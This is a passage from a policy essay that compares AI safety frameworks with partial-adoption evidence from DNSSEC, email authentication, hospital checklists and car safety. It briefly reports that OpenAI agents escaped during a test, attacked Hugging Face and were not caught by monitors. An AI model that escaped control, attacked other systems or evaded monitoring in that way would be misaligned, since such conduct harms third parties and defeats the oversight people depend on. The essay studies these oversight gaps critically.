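| Evaluations | Required before release and during the model's life | The developer must explain how it assesses catastrophic risk and publish a summary of the results | Much the same as California |
| Capability thresholds | Required, and they must be measurable, but the developer chooses them | The developer must describe the thresholds it uses, but the law doesn't say how precise they must be | Much the same as California |
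| Safeguards | Must be good enough to keep the risk acceptable | The developer must describe its safeguards and follow its own description | Much the same as California |
| Stop commitment | The developer may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable | None required | None required, since the amendments removed the ban on risky releases |
| Outside checks | Outside evaluators, with exceptions, and supervision by the EU's AI Office | No audit required, but the developer must describe its use of third parties, and the attorney general can seek fines | Similar to California, with a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator |

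The two state laws mostly require a company to write a policy, publish it and follow it. California requires large developers to have a framework, which several signatories of the Seoul pledge have gone without elsewhere. But neither law specifies where a developer must set a threshold, and a framework with no promise to stop would satisfy both.

The EU code is the only one of the three with a rule about stopping. The developer still decides what level of risk is acceptable, but it has to explain its decision to the AI Office, and the EU can restrict a model or order its withdrawal. The two main exceptions to the requirement for outside evaluators are for a new model similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and for a developer that has looked for qualified evaluators and can't find any. Companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but they must then show in some other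 way that they comply with the EU AI Act.

Some less conspicuous provisions of California's law help outsiders discover broken promises. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which the public would otherwise never hear about. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which matters because an employee may know that a pause never happened even when an evaluator based at the company doesn't.

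### Why a fine can make promises vaguer

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A fine of that size would rarely change an important decision, since it is a thousandth of the $1 billion that the developer in the earlier example gained on average by not delaying its launch.

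Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a developer with revenue of $50 billion. A fine that size would make the developer wait only if it thought it had at least a two-in-three chance of paying the full amount, because an expected fine of less than $1 billion would not be enough.

Fining companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write vague ones. Suppose one company promises to fix any universal jailbreak within seven days or suspend the model, and another promises to "respond appropriately". Both take nine days to fix one. The first company has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although they behaved identically and the first gave the public more useful information. A proven violation could also lead to bad publicity and private lawsuits, so companies have more reason to be vague than the fine alone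 would give them.

When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's defence relied partly on an unclear sentence in that framework. California's law isn't the only reason for vague wording, since xAI had already softened its framework a month before the governor signed the bill. Nobody seems to have measured whether the law has made frameworks vaguer since then.

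Lawmakers can reduce the problem by setting minimum standards for clarity, as the EU code does when it requires measurable thresholds. A company could still respond with a threshold that is clear but far too high. To prevent that, someone outside the company has to judge whether the threshold is appropriate, which takes much more expertise than checking whether the company obeyed it. California's law prohibits materially misleading statements about compliance, but a vague promise isn't necessarily misleading.

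### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A court can also judge a company by what it did, regardless of what it promised in its framework. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, the same day the company announced its embedded assessors. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

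That allegation doesn't depend on how carefully OpenAI worded its policy. If the court accepts it, other developers will have less to gain from vague promises, because a vague framework doesn't make harm less foreseeable. The decision to continue the test after the June 27 alert looks bad for OpenAI, but the company can reply that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws.

Lawsuits are a limited check on safety because they come after the harm, and they would be little use after a catastrophe whose damages a company could never afford to pay. They can also give companies a reason not to monitor their models closely, since the logs would show every warning a company ignored, and a company without logs can say it didn't know. Courts can counter this incentive by treating a failure to monitor as negligence in itself, and laws can require companies to keep and report the records.

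### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026 Amodei outlined a federal law that would fill many of the gaps in the state laws. It would include mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and government control over the pace of frontier development. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, whereas Anthropic's own voluntary trial lasts only 14 days.

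Compared with California's law, the main additions are mandatory outside checks and an outside authority with the power to halt a training run. A developer could no longer end an evaluator's access over a report it disliked, and the people who would lose money from a halt would no longer be the only ones who could order it. Evaluators would still need to find problems in time, and officials would need enough expertise to act on the findings.

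Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, for instance by burdening their competitors. That suspicion is reasonable when a company proposes rules for its own industry. Anthropic already has METR's staff in its offices, so a law requiring embedded evaluators would cost it little, while some of its competitors would have to start from nothing. Fixed costs are also harder on small companies. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, and one with $500 million would spend 10%.

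The charge is less convincing for the waiting period, which would also slow Anthropic's own research. Still, if every leading company had to wait equally long, each might find it easier to avoid being surprised by the others and to keep its position. Whether the law protected the leading companies would depend on details the outline leaves open, especially which developers it covered.

Lawmakers could answer much of the objection while keeping outside checks. California and New York already limit their main requirements to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A federal law could do the same, and could let a public body choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the industry. A voluntary system gives companies more control over their regulation than almost any law would, because they can write their own frameworks and choose and dismiss their own evaluators.

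## What happened when other fields adopted standards in part

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program did not measurably reduce pollution, with or without outside audits. Researchers have also measured partial adoption in internet security, hospitals and cars, and their results vary widely. Wearing a seat belt gives a driver most of the available protection even in a car with no airbag, but signing a website's address records provides no protection if visitors' internet providers don't check the signatures.

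### Internet signatures that nobody checks

When someone types in a web address, their computer requests the site's numerical address from a server called a resolver. Internet providers run most resolvers, and companies such as Google offer public ones. The resolver finds the numerical address through the Domain Name System (DNS), which originally had no way to detect forged answers. An attacker who supplied a false answer could send a bank's customers to a fake site.

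An extension called DNSSEC prevents this with digital signatures, but only if three parties do their jobs:

1. The domain's owner, or its hosting company, signs the domain's records and publishes the key needed to check them.
2. The organization that runs the level above, such as .com, publishes a fingerprint of that key. Otherwise an attacker could sign a forged answer with a key of their own. Each level vouches for the one below it, starting from a root key that resolvers already know.
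3. The user's resolver asks for the signatures, checks the whole chain and rejects any answer that fails.

A resolver that finds no fingerprint has to treat the domain as unsigned and accept whatever answer it gets, because most domains are unsigned.

Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues, in *A Longitudinal, End-to-End View of the DNSSEC Ecosystem*, measured how often each party did its job, using daily records for about 147 million .com, .net and .org domains from March 2015 to December 2016. No more than about 1% of the domains had signing keys. Of those, 31% lacked at least one record that a resolver would need, usually the fingerprint.

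To test resolvers, the researchers set up a domain with deliberately broken signatures and looked it up through a paid service that routes traffic through its users' computers around the world. About 83% of the 59,513 resolvers asked for signatures. But of the 4,427 of these that the researchers could test thoroughly, only 12% checked the signatures they received, and 82% accepted the broken ones without checking.

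If every signed domain and every resolver handled the same amount of traffic, the chance that DNSSEC protected a lookup of a signed domain would be about 0.69 × 0.83 × 0.12, or 7%. It would rise only to 10% if every owner added the missing records, but to 57% if every resolver that asked for signatures also checked them. The true figure could be quite different, since some resolvers serve far more people than others, and Google's and Comcast's both check signatures. Still, an owner who had done everything right might have given visitors very little protection, because so few resolvers checked signatures.

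A few hosting companies were responsible for most of the missing fingerprints. Loopia, a Swedish host, managed more than 131,000 signed domains, but only one had a fingerprint in the level above, and that fingerprint was incorrect. When Chung and colleagues asked four such companies why, one administrator replied that DNSSEC was probably no longer a high priority there. Fingerprints can also be missing because of domain owners. Chung, Levin and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the role of registrars*, found that owners who use an outside DNS operator such as Cloudflare have to complete several steps themselves, and that 40% of them don't finish.

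The registries for Dutch (.nl) and Swedish (.se) addresses did better. They gave a discount to domains that used DNSSEC, and they tested the records every day for errors. About 47% of .nl domains and 14% of .se domains used DNSSEC. Those figures don't show how much of the effect came from the discount and how much from the daily tests, but a discount alone would have rewarded hosts like Loopia for signatures that nobody could check.

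Partial adoption could even do some harm. Signatures make DNS answers longer, and a very long answer travels in several pieces, which lets an attacker insert false data if the resolver doesn't check signatures. Few domains sent answers that long. But many domains needlessly signed their keys twice, and among these the share sending such long answers would have risen from 0.8% to 4.6% if they had switched to stronger keys. A domain owner who strengthened its keys could have made users less safe if their resolvers didn't check signatures.

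All these figures describe the internet up to early 2017. Checking was already spreading then, particularly in Africa and Asia, as more people switched to Google's resolver.

### Email policies that only monitor

A standard called DMARC addresses a similar problem in email, where anyone can write a false name in the "From" line. The receiving mail system checks whether the message came from a server that the domain's owner has approved, and it also checks a digital signature. A message passes if at least one of these checks succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line.

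If the message fails, the receiving system looks up the policy the domain's owner has published. With "reject", the owner asks the system to refuse the message. With "quarantine", the owner asks the system to treat it as suspicious, usually by putting it in the spam folder. With "none", the owner requests no action. Under any of these policies, the owner can receive reports on who has been sending mail in its name.

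Starting with a DMARC policy of "none" is sensible because the reports let a company find and fix mistakes before it blocks any mail. A company that rejected messages that failed the check from the first day might block all its payslips because its payroll provider was missing from the approved list. But many domain owners never move to a stricter policy, so a forged invoice reaches the customer much as it would without DMARC, though the reports can alert the company afterwards.

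Since 2024, Google has required bulk senders to Gmail users to publish a DMARC policy, but a policy of "none" is enough to comply. Counting the domains with DMARC therefore overstates how many it protects at all. Similarly, AI frameworks looked more complete in METR's count of their elements than in SaferAI's scores.

An AI developer could reasonably use a new evaluation in the same way, running it for a few months without a threshold to learn what normal results look like. The email case suggests setting the trial's end date in advance, because otherwise nobody has to make the decision that might block something important.

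### Central lines and the 95% level

Hospitals have measured partial adoption more thoroughly than most organizations because they treat many patients and count infections and deaths. One well-studied case is the central line, a tube that doctors insert into a large vein to deliver drugs or fluids. Bacteria that enter with the tube can cause a bloodstream infection, which is often serious and sometimes fatal.

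American hospitals have widely adopted a "bundle" of five precautions for central lines, which are catheters placed in large veins. Staff wash their hands, use full sterile coverings, disinfect the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid placing the line in the groin, and ask every day whether the patient still needs it. Furuya, Dick and colleagues (2011), in *Central Line Bundle Implementation in US Intensive Care Units*, surveyed 415 intensive care units in 250 hospitals and compared their practices with their infection rates.

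About half of the units had a written policy on the bundle. Fewer than half of those monitored whether staff followed it, and of the 91 that did, only 35 reported following it at least 95% of the time. So about 8% of all the units had a policy, monitored compliance and nearly always complied. Furuya and colleagues found lower infection rates only in those units. Neither a policy alone nor monitoring with lower compliance made a difference, although the researchers didn't publish the estimates for these comparisons.

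Yet a unit didn't seem to need the whole bundle. Furuya and colleagues estimated that a unit that followed none of the precautions reliably could cut its infections by 38%, from about 2.7 to 1.7 per 1,000 days of line use, by following just one at least 95% of the time. They found no significant benefit from following every precaution, compared with following some or none, but few units followed them all, so the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

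These results fit together if reliability matters more than the number of precautions. But it is odd that moderate compliance showed no benefit. If a precaution works whenever staff use it, a unit that uses it 80% of the time should get about 80% of the benefit. Perhaps staff skip precautions in the hurried cases where infection is most likely. Managers who reported moderate compliance may also have overestimated it, or the units above 95% may simply have been better run.

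Furuya and colleagues partly addressed the concern that good management, rather than the bundle, explained the lower rate of central-line infections. Patients on ventilators often get pneumonia. Good management should reduce it too, but the central-line precautions aren't meant to prevent it. Units that followed the bundle had no less pneumonia than the others.

The 38% estimate has other weaknesses. It leaves out chlorhexidine, which weakened the result when included, and none of the precautions had a significant effect when the researchers examined them separately. The hospitals also reported their own compliance, and 43% of those invited didn't take part.

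*Impact of two bundles on central catheter-related bloodstream infection* (Padilla Fortunatti, 2017) describes a Chilean intensive care unit that introduced one set of rules for inserting central catheters and another for maintaining them. Staff followed the insertion rules 94.7% of the time but the maintenance rules only 62.9% of the time. Bloodstream infections still fell by more than half, from 3.48 to 1.52 per 1,000 days. This was a small before-and-after comparison lasting six months, so other changes in the unit could explain some of the improvement.

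### Surgical checklists completed in part

The World Health Organization (WHO) developed its 19-item surgical safety checklist in 2008. The checklist has three stages: sign-in before the anesthetic, time-out before the first cut and sign-out before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms aloud, for example, that it has the right patient and the correct side of the body.

*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients at eight hospitals in different countries before and after the hospitals introduced the checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11% to 7%. Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the checklist, but their staff often completed only part of it.

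In 2012, van Klei, Hoff and colleagues published a study of 25,513 adult patients at a Dutch university hospital. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that the odds of death were 15% lower after the hospital introduced the surgical safety checklist. For patients whose checklists were complete, the odds were 56% lower. Patients with partly completed checklists or none at all did no better than patients had before the hospital introduced it.

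The patients with complete checklists were different from the rest, so this is weaker evidence that a partial checklist is worthless than it appears. The researchers said that critically ill patients who needed emergency surgery were less likely to have a completed checklist, according to Fox News' *Study: Surgery Checklist Works, but Benefits Vary* (2015). Such patients are also far more likely to die. In *Pooled analysis of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist use and mortality*, 12.8% of patients died within 30 days of emergency abdominal surgery, compared with 1.3% after planned surgery.

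The comparison could make a useless checklist look effective. Suppose a hospital with those two death rates performs 9,000 planned operations and 1,000 emergency ones, and its checklist has no effect. If staff complete it for half of the planned operations but only a tenth of the emergencies, about 1.5% of the patients with a complete checklist will die, compared with about 3.2% of the others. The checklist will seem to halve the death rate only because staff had less time to complete it for emergency patients, who were already more likely to die.

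Van Klei and colleagues adjusted for factors including patients' other illnesses and the type of surgery, which should have removed some of this bias but probably not all of it. A surgeon can see that a patient is deteriorating before the hospital's records show it, and a team rushing that patient to intensive care may skip the sign-out. The 15% reduction is less prone to this bias because it comes from comparing all patients before and after the change, whether or not their checklists were complete. But it could include the effects of other improvements at the hospital over the same period.

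The "partial" group also combined patients with anywhere from one to 21 of the Dutch hospital's 22 checklist items completed, as Mayer, Sevdalis and colleagues point out in *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project*. In their own study of 6,714 patients at five English hospital organizations, they recorded how many of the checklist's three stages each team completed.

| Stages completed | Patients | Patients with complications | Adjusted odds of a complication, compared with no checklist |
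|---|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 16.9% | 1 |
| One | 270 | 15.2% | 0.98 |
| Two | 2,052 | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Three | 4,172 | 9.7% | 0.57 |

Only the result for all three stages was statistically significant. The analysis adjusted for each patient's predicted risk and whether the operation was an emergency, so it dealt with the main problem in the Dutch study more directly. Completing the checklist had no detectable effect on deaths, but fewer than 1% of the patients died, too few to study.

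The last stage seems to bring the largest gain, as expected if the stages are complements. But the sign-out might also be the most useful stage on its own. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing teams that did only the sign-out with teams that did nothing, and only three of the 6,714 patients had a sign-out alone. When teams skipped any stage, they nearly always skipped the sign-out, because by then the surgeon and nurses were preparing for the next patient. Teams that did it anyway may have been more careful in general.

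SURPASS, a longer Dutch checklist that covers a patient's stay from admission to discharge, gave a more encouraging result for incomplete use. HMP Global Learning Network reports 7.1 complications per 100 patients when staff completed more than 80% of the items, the median share, and 11.7 when they completed less. Many of the checklists in the better group must have been incomplete. This comparison could have the same bias as van Klei's, but it doesn't suggest that a team has to complete every item before patients benefit.

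### When Ontario required hospitals to report checklist use

From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario made hospitals publicly report how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covered more than 215,000 procedures at 101 hospitals, comparing three months of surgery before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months after.

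The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance, and complications barely changed. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early, perhaps because they were more enthusiastic about it, did no better than the rest.

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. But Urbach and colleagues note that staff at the Dutch hospital, whose records allowed a closer look, had fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Ontario required no formal team training, so some of its hospitals may have filled in the checklist without properly doing the checks. Urbach and colleagues also suggest that the checklist may be less effective than Haynes and colleagues thought, and that staff at the original eight hospitals may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were watching.

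Ontario's results rule out the near-halving of deaths that Haynes and colleagues reported, at least for that health system, but not a smaller benefit. The uncertainty range for Urbach's estimate is from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which includes the 15% reduction at the Dutch hospital.

Later research has left the average effect of checklists uncertain. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 25 studies, only four of which had a control group from the same period. Complications fell significantly in ten of the 20 studies that measured them and rose in one. Deaths fell significantly in four of 18 and rose in one. The benefits seemed larger in developing countries, where more of the basic steps may have been missing beforehand.

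The review does include two randomized trials, which avoid most of the problems with the other evidence. In a Norwegian trial that combined the checklist with staff education, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. In an Indian trial, 5.7% of patients died with the checklist and 10% without it. A checklist can help when hospitals introduce it carefully. Ontario's experience suggests that a government can't get the same result just by requiring hospitals to report that they use one.

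### Seat belts and airbags

Seat belts and airbags are a much simpler case, because each protects people without the other. *Lives Saved FAQs* (2009), from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, estimates this protection for drivers of ordinary cars in crashes that would otherwise kill them.

| Protection | Reduction in the risk of death |
|---|---|
| Frontal airbag alone | 14% |
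| Three-point seat belt alone | 48% |
| Both | 54% |

The combined figure is less than the sum of the separate ones because the belt and the airbag would save some of the same people. The belt saves 48% of drivers, and the airbag then saves 11% of the remaining 52%, which adds about 6 percentage points. An airbag adds 14 points for a driver without a belt but only 6 for a driver with one, so the two are partial substitutes. The belt alone provides almost 90% of the full protection, while the airbag alone provides only about a quarter.

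These estimates come from comparing people with and without each device in similar crashes, and they average over many kinds of accident. They cover drivers over 12. NHTSA credits airbags with no benefit for younger children, and *Estimating the Lives Saved by Safety Belts and Air Bags* (Glassbrenner, 2003) notes the agency's advice to keep these children away from seats with airbags where possible. So a device that works well alone can be wrong for some people.

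Glassbrenner also shows why it can be impossible to say how much each device contributed. She estimated that 4,127 drivers of cars with three-point belts survived crashes in 2001 because they had both a belt and an airbag. Belts could account for 3,051 to 3,687 of them, and airbags for the rest. Any split in that range is scientifically valid, so NHTSA had to choose one as a matter of policy, and it chose to give belts as much credit as possible. On that basis, it estimated that belts saved 14,668 lives in 2016 and frontal airbags saved 2,756.

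The same problem would arise for an AI developer with both good safeguards and a firm commitment to stop. If it avoided a disaster, either one alone might have been enough, and nobody could tell how much each had contributed.

### Parts in sequence and parts in parallel

The parts of DNSSEC work in sequence, so each needs the others, unlike seat belts and airbags, which work in parallel, so either can save a driver if the other fails. The simplest way to tell which arrangement a standard has is to imagine removing one part completely and ask whether the rest would still protect anyone.

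Many standards combine measures that work independently with steps that depend on each other. The precautions for central lines are mostly independent, since a sterile gown keeps out some bacteria whether or not anyone has chosen the best vein. But each precaution depends on the hospital adopting it, staff following it and someone noticing when they don't. An airbag similarly needs a sensor to detect the crash before it can inflate. This may be why Furuya and colleagues found that a unit could omit some precautions but still needed reliable compliance.

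An AI safety framework has the same mixed structure. Its evaluations, thresholds and response work in sequence, but within the response, safeguards and stopping can partly replace each other.

| Standard | Arrangement | Closest equivalent in an AI framework | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNSSEC | Sequence | Evaluations, thresholds and a response | Several organizations control the parts, and outsiders can test them |
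| DMARC with a policy of "none" | Sequence with no response | Evaluations that trigger nothing | Forgeries are common, so the owner soon sees what it is failing to stop |
| Central-line bundle | Mostly parallel | Safeguards that staff apply more or less reliably | Infections are frequent enough to count |
| Surgical checklist | Mixed | Internal review before a launch | Teams use it thousands of times a year |
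| Seat belt and airbag | Parallel | Safeguards and stopping | Crashes don't adapt to the protection |

DNSSEC is the closest match for the problem of evaluations without consequences. A resolver that fetches signatures and ignores them is much like a company that tests its models and launches on schedule whatever the results. But AI developers have less excuse, because they control their own tests, thresholds and safeguards and could fix most of the gaps themselves, whereas a domain's owner can't make anyone else's resolver check signatures. Developers' failures are also harder to detect. Chung and colleagues could test thousands of resolvers from outside without help from the organizations that ran them, but outsiders can't test in that way whether a developer would really stop.

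The hospital studies are most useful as a warning about incomplete coverage and reliance on reported compliance. In July 2026, OpenAI had monitors that worked well on most of its models, but not on the one that attacked Hugging Face. A hospital with 80% compliance is in a similar position, particularly if staff skip the precautions in the most dangerous cases. A developer's statement that it followed its framework may be accurate and still reveal little about how carefully it did so, as with Ontario's 98% reported compliance.

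Seat belts are the most hopeful comparison but probably the least reliable, because AI developers face attackers who look for the weakest protection, and drivers face no such opponent. Suppose a developer's misuse filter stops 95% of attempts to get dangerous help from its product, and its security stops half of attempts to steal the model. If attackers tried each route equally often, the developer would stop about 72% of attempts. Once attackers learned that theft was easier, they would all try it, and the developer would stop only 50%. Deliberate attackers can therefore make the weakest of several parallel protections matter most.

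The outcomes also differ in how easy they are to count. Mayer and colleagues couldn't detect an effect on deaths among 6,714 patients because deaths were too rare. AI catastrophes should be far rarer, so no developer can show that its framework works by comparing disaster rates before and after adopting it. A developer would have to measure more frequent events, such as successful jailbreaks, unmonitored runs and alerts that staff dismissed, much as hospitals track both infections and how often staff follow the precautions.

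## Whether a partial framework is better than none

A hospital that follows its precautions 80% of the time is probably safer than one with no precautions. But an AI company with part of a safety framework might not be safer than one without, because other people may behave differently once they know the framework exists. In the earlier formula, adding a part never reduces the harm averted. The case against partial frameworks therefore depends mostly on the risk that people will trust a framework more than its contents justify, which the formula leaves out.

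### False assurance

A hospital buying an AI system might check that the supplier has published a safety framework but not read it. A legislator might decide that a new law can wait because the leading companies already have frameworks. An engineer at one of these companies might see a worrying test result and assume that the people in charge of the framework are dealing with it.

Suppose a framework averts a share *a* of the harm a model would otherwise do, but the trust it creates leads people to take more risk with the model, by a proportion *r*. The remaining harm is (1 − a) × (1 + r) times the original amount, so the framework is worse than none if:

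r > a / (1 − a)

In the earlier examples, a framework whose tests rarely triggered its rule averted 9% of the harm. It would do more harm than good if people took 10% more risk because of it. A framework with no stop commitment averted 49%, so people would have to take almost twice as much risk to cancel the benefit. For the complete framework, which averted 78%, they would have to take about four and a half times as much. False assurance is therefore most dangerous when a framework is weak but looks complete.

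In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, MIRI, an AI safety nonprofit, examined five company documents and concluded that the frameworks leave dangerous gaps and that the companies "systematically communicate in ways that hide the hard problems". *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* argues that even calling these policies "responsible" is misleading if a company can't rule out a 1% risk of human extinction.

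These arguments are about what the documents imply, and nobody seems to have measured how much extra risk anyone takes because of those documents. Trust was clearly misplaced in at least one case, when many people thought Anthropic's old promise to pause was binding even though a footnote let the company out of it. But I don't know of anyone who took a particular risk because of that mistake. A company could spend an afternoon listing the missing parts of its framework on the first page, which would make such mistakes less likely.

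### Risk compensation

People sometimes take more risk when they are better protected, which economists call risk compensation. The best-known study is Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), which looked at the safety equipment the US government began requiring in cars in the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without this equipment. Peltzman concluded that the rules hadn't reduced deaths at all, largely because drivers responded by driving more dangerously. Some of his data suggested that fewer people in cars died but more pedestrians did.

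Later research mostly hasn't supported such a large effect. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths, though by less than the US road safety regulator had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive carelessly. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) found that professional stock car racers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer, but not by enough to cancel the benefit. Some compensation is therefore plausible, but it would be surprising if it usually cancelled the whole benefit.

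AI developers have a stronger reason to compensate than drivers do, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Safety frameworks are also partly designed to allow compensation. An if-then rule lets a company release a more dangerous model once it has better safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. This is sensible if the safeguards work as well as the company thinks.

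Suppose a developer believes that its new filter stops 95% of misuse, so it releases a model that could do ten times as much harm as its last one. If the developer is right, the new model will do half the harm the old one would have done without a filter (10 × 0.05 = 0.5). If the filter stops only 50% of misuse, the new model will do five times as much harm as the old one without a filter, so keeping the old model unfiltered would have been safer.

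A seat belt gives a driver some protection, whereas an AI company's undefined safeguard may provide none. In that case, nothing offsets the extra risk that people take because of the safeguard.

### The theorem of the second best

Even if nobody is falsely reassured, adopting as much of an ideal framework as possible can be a mistake. In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result of this kind, the theorem of the second best. When one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the other conditions isn't necessarily the best remaining option. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, gives the example of a baker who starts a chocolate cake and finds there is no chocolate. The baker should choose another recipe or buy a cake rather than follow the rest of the instructions.

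Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, separates the mathematics from its usual economic setting. The problem is to choose quantities x₁ to xₙ that make some goal F as large as possible, subject to a limit G on what is achievable together. At the best point, every quantity satisfies:

Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ

Here Fᵢ is how much the goal gains from a small increase in quantity i, and Gᵢ is how much of the limit that increase uses up. The rate at which we would want to swap one quantity for another therefore equals the rate at which we can. Suppose something prevents this equality from holding for quantity 1. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that at the best point still available, the equations for the other quantities generally change too. They stay the same only in special cases, where the quantities' effects on the goal and on the limit are separate enough.

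Lipsey's *Generality Versus Context Specificity* gives a numerical example of an economy with three goods, where having no taxes is best. If one good has a 10% tax that can't be removed, the tax pushes people towards the other two. The best tax on the second good is then 4.8%, not zero, because it partly corrects the distortion. If the second good already has a tax of less than about 9.8%, abolishing that tax makes people worse off.

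The theorem applies to a safety framework when its parts compete for the same money or staff. Suppose a developer can divide ten teams between evaluations and safeguards. Each team adds 0.1 either to the chance of detecting a danger, which is capped at 0.9, or to the chance that safeguards are ready. Detection triggers the rule 90% of the time. If the company stops 90% of the time when safeguards aren't ready, it should put nine teams on evaluations and one on safeguards, which averts 74% of the harm.

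If the company will never stop, the same division averts only 8%, compared with 23% if the teams were divided equally, because the company keeps finding dangers it can't do anything about. A company that refuses to commit to stopping therefore shouldn't copy the rest of the framework from a company that has made that commitment.

But the theorem doesn't imply that a partial framework is worse than nothing. Even the badly divided teams avert 8% of the harm, and having no teams would avert none. Schwarz points out in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that the result is about the ratios between quantities that trade off against each other. It doesn't show that we should stop trying to get more of whatever is good in itself.

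The theorem also gives no rule for what to do instead. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that policy makers who don't know which way to depart from the ideal rule should follow it anyway. Lipsey replies that Ng's assumptions favour leaving things as they are, and that under more realistic assumptions there is no general rule. He thinks we can still answer narrower questions, such as which policy would cut pollution by a given amount most cheaply, if we know enough about the particular case. For a safety framework, that means looking at which parts a company already has.

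*The Epistemology of Second Best* extends the idea to information, and argues that more knowledge won't necessarily lead to better decisions, even if it is free. The developer in the earlier example ended up worse off in this way when it mistook a weak test for proof of safety.

### Partial frameworks as stepping stones

The best argument for a partial framework is that it can lead to a better one. A company that runs evaluations has to hire people who know how, and those people learn what the tests miss. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts or letting it reason step by step. In one area, the tests weren't designed to provide the safety buffer the policy called for. The company judged the danger small, but the same flaws could have been serious if its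 models had been more capable.

A company can also publish a plan for safeguards before they are ready. In the same update, Anthropic described safeguards it hadn't finished building: controls on who could use a model, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, and a procedure for dealing with new jailbreaks. It called the description non-binding. Seven months later, it launched Claude Opus 4 with the classifiers working.

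Weak public frameworks give lawmakers something to build on. Williams and Freund note that company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Lawmakers might have required something similar anyway, but it is easier to demand that a company publish a risk policy when several of its competitors already do. Williams and Freund also say that an honest modest policy is better than a strong promise the company won't keep. This favours some partial frameworks too, because outsiders who know that a company won't stop can plan for that.

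Whether a weak framework is better than none depends heavily on how it changes the chance of adopting a complete one. Suppose a company with no framework has a 20% chance of adopting a complete one, which averts 78% of the harm, before it builds a dangerous model. Its expected share of harm averted is 0.2 × 0.78, or about 16%. If it first adopts a weak framework that averts 9%, and this raises the chance of completing it in time to 40%, the expected share rises to 37%. But the weak framework might satisfy the company's critics and take away the pressure to improve. It would be worse than no framework only if it roughly halved the chance of completion, to below about 10%.

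### Whether frameworks have improved since 2023

*Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* rejects the argument that weak frameworks will grow into strong ones, arguing that nobody had given evidence of a framework ever improving substantially within a few years. The companies have since revised their frameworks often enough to provide some evidence, but it is mixed.

Anthropic has added quite a lot to its framework, and other companies have improved theirs too. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately well-funded government develop weapons. In April 2026, the trust that helps oversee the company gained the power to ask for outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. OpenAI introduced separate reports on its safeguards and later extended its monitoring, and Meta's framework now covers loss of control.

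But some of the most demanding provisions have become weaker. Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause. In October 2024 it had already doubled the interval between tests from three months to six, saying it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. That is reasonable, though models could change considerably between tests.

Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework and two of xAI's. Google DeepMind's earlier version had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerated AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. The later version refers only to "historical rates", without a number. It also lets the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. xAI promised in its first version that outsiders would test its safeguards, but not in its second.

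Stelling and colleagues caution that a company might simplify its public document while improving what it does internally. But a change log that gave reasons would have taken very little effort, and without one, I would give the companies less benefit of the doubt.

Most of the additions make companies test, report or consult more, which takes staff and money, while the losses are mostly in numbers and promises that could one day stop a launch. Williams and Freund observe a similar split at Anthropic, which kept its existing safeguards when it rewrote its policy but weakened its commitments to stronger ones.

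The stepping-stone argument therefore looks right about skills and information, but doubtful about stopping. The evidence covers only a few companies over three years, and OpenAI's expensive new monitoring is an exception. But OpenAI added that monitoring after its models had attacked another company, so the exception isn't very encouraging.

### Which part to add first

The formula for harm averted was e × t × [s + (1 − s) × p], where e is detection, t is whether detection triggers the rule, s is whether safeguards are ready and p is whether the company stops if they aren't. How much a new part adds depends on the other parts. The table uses the same illustrative values as before, except where stated.

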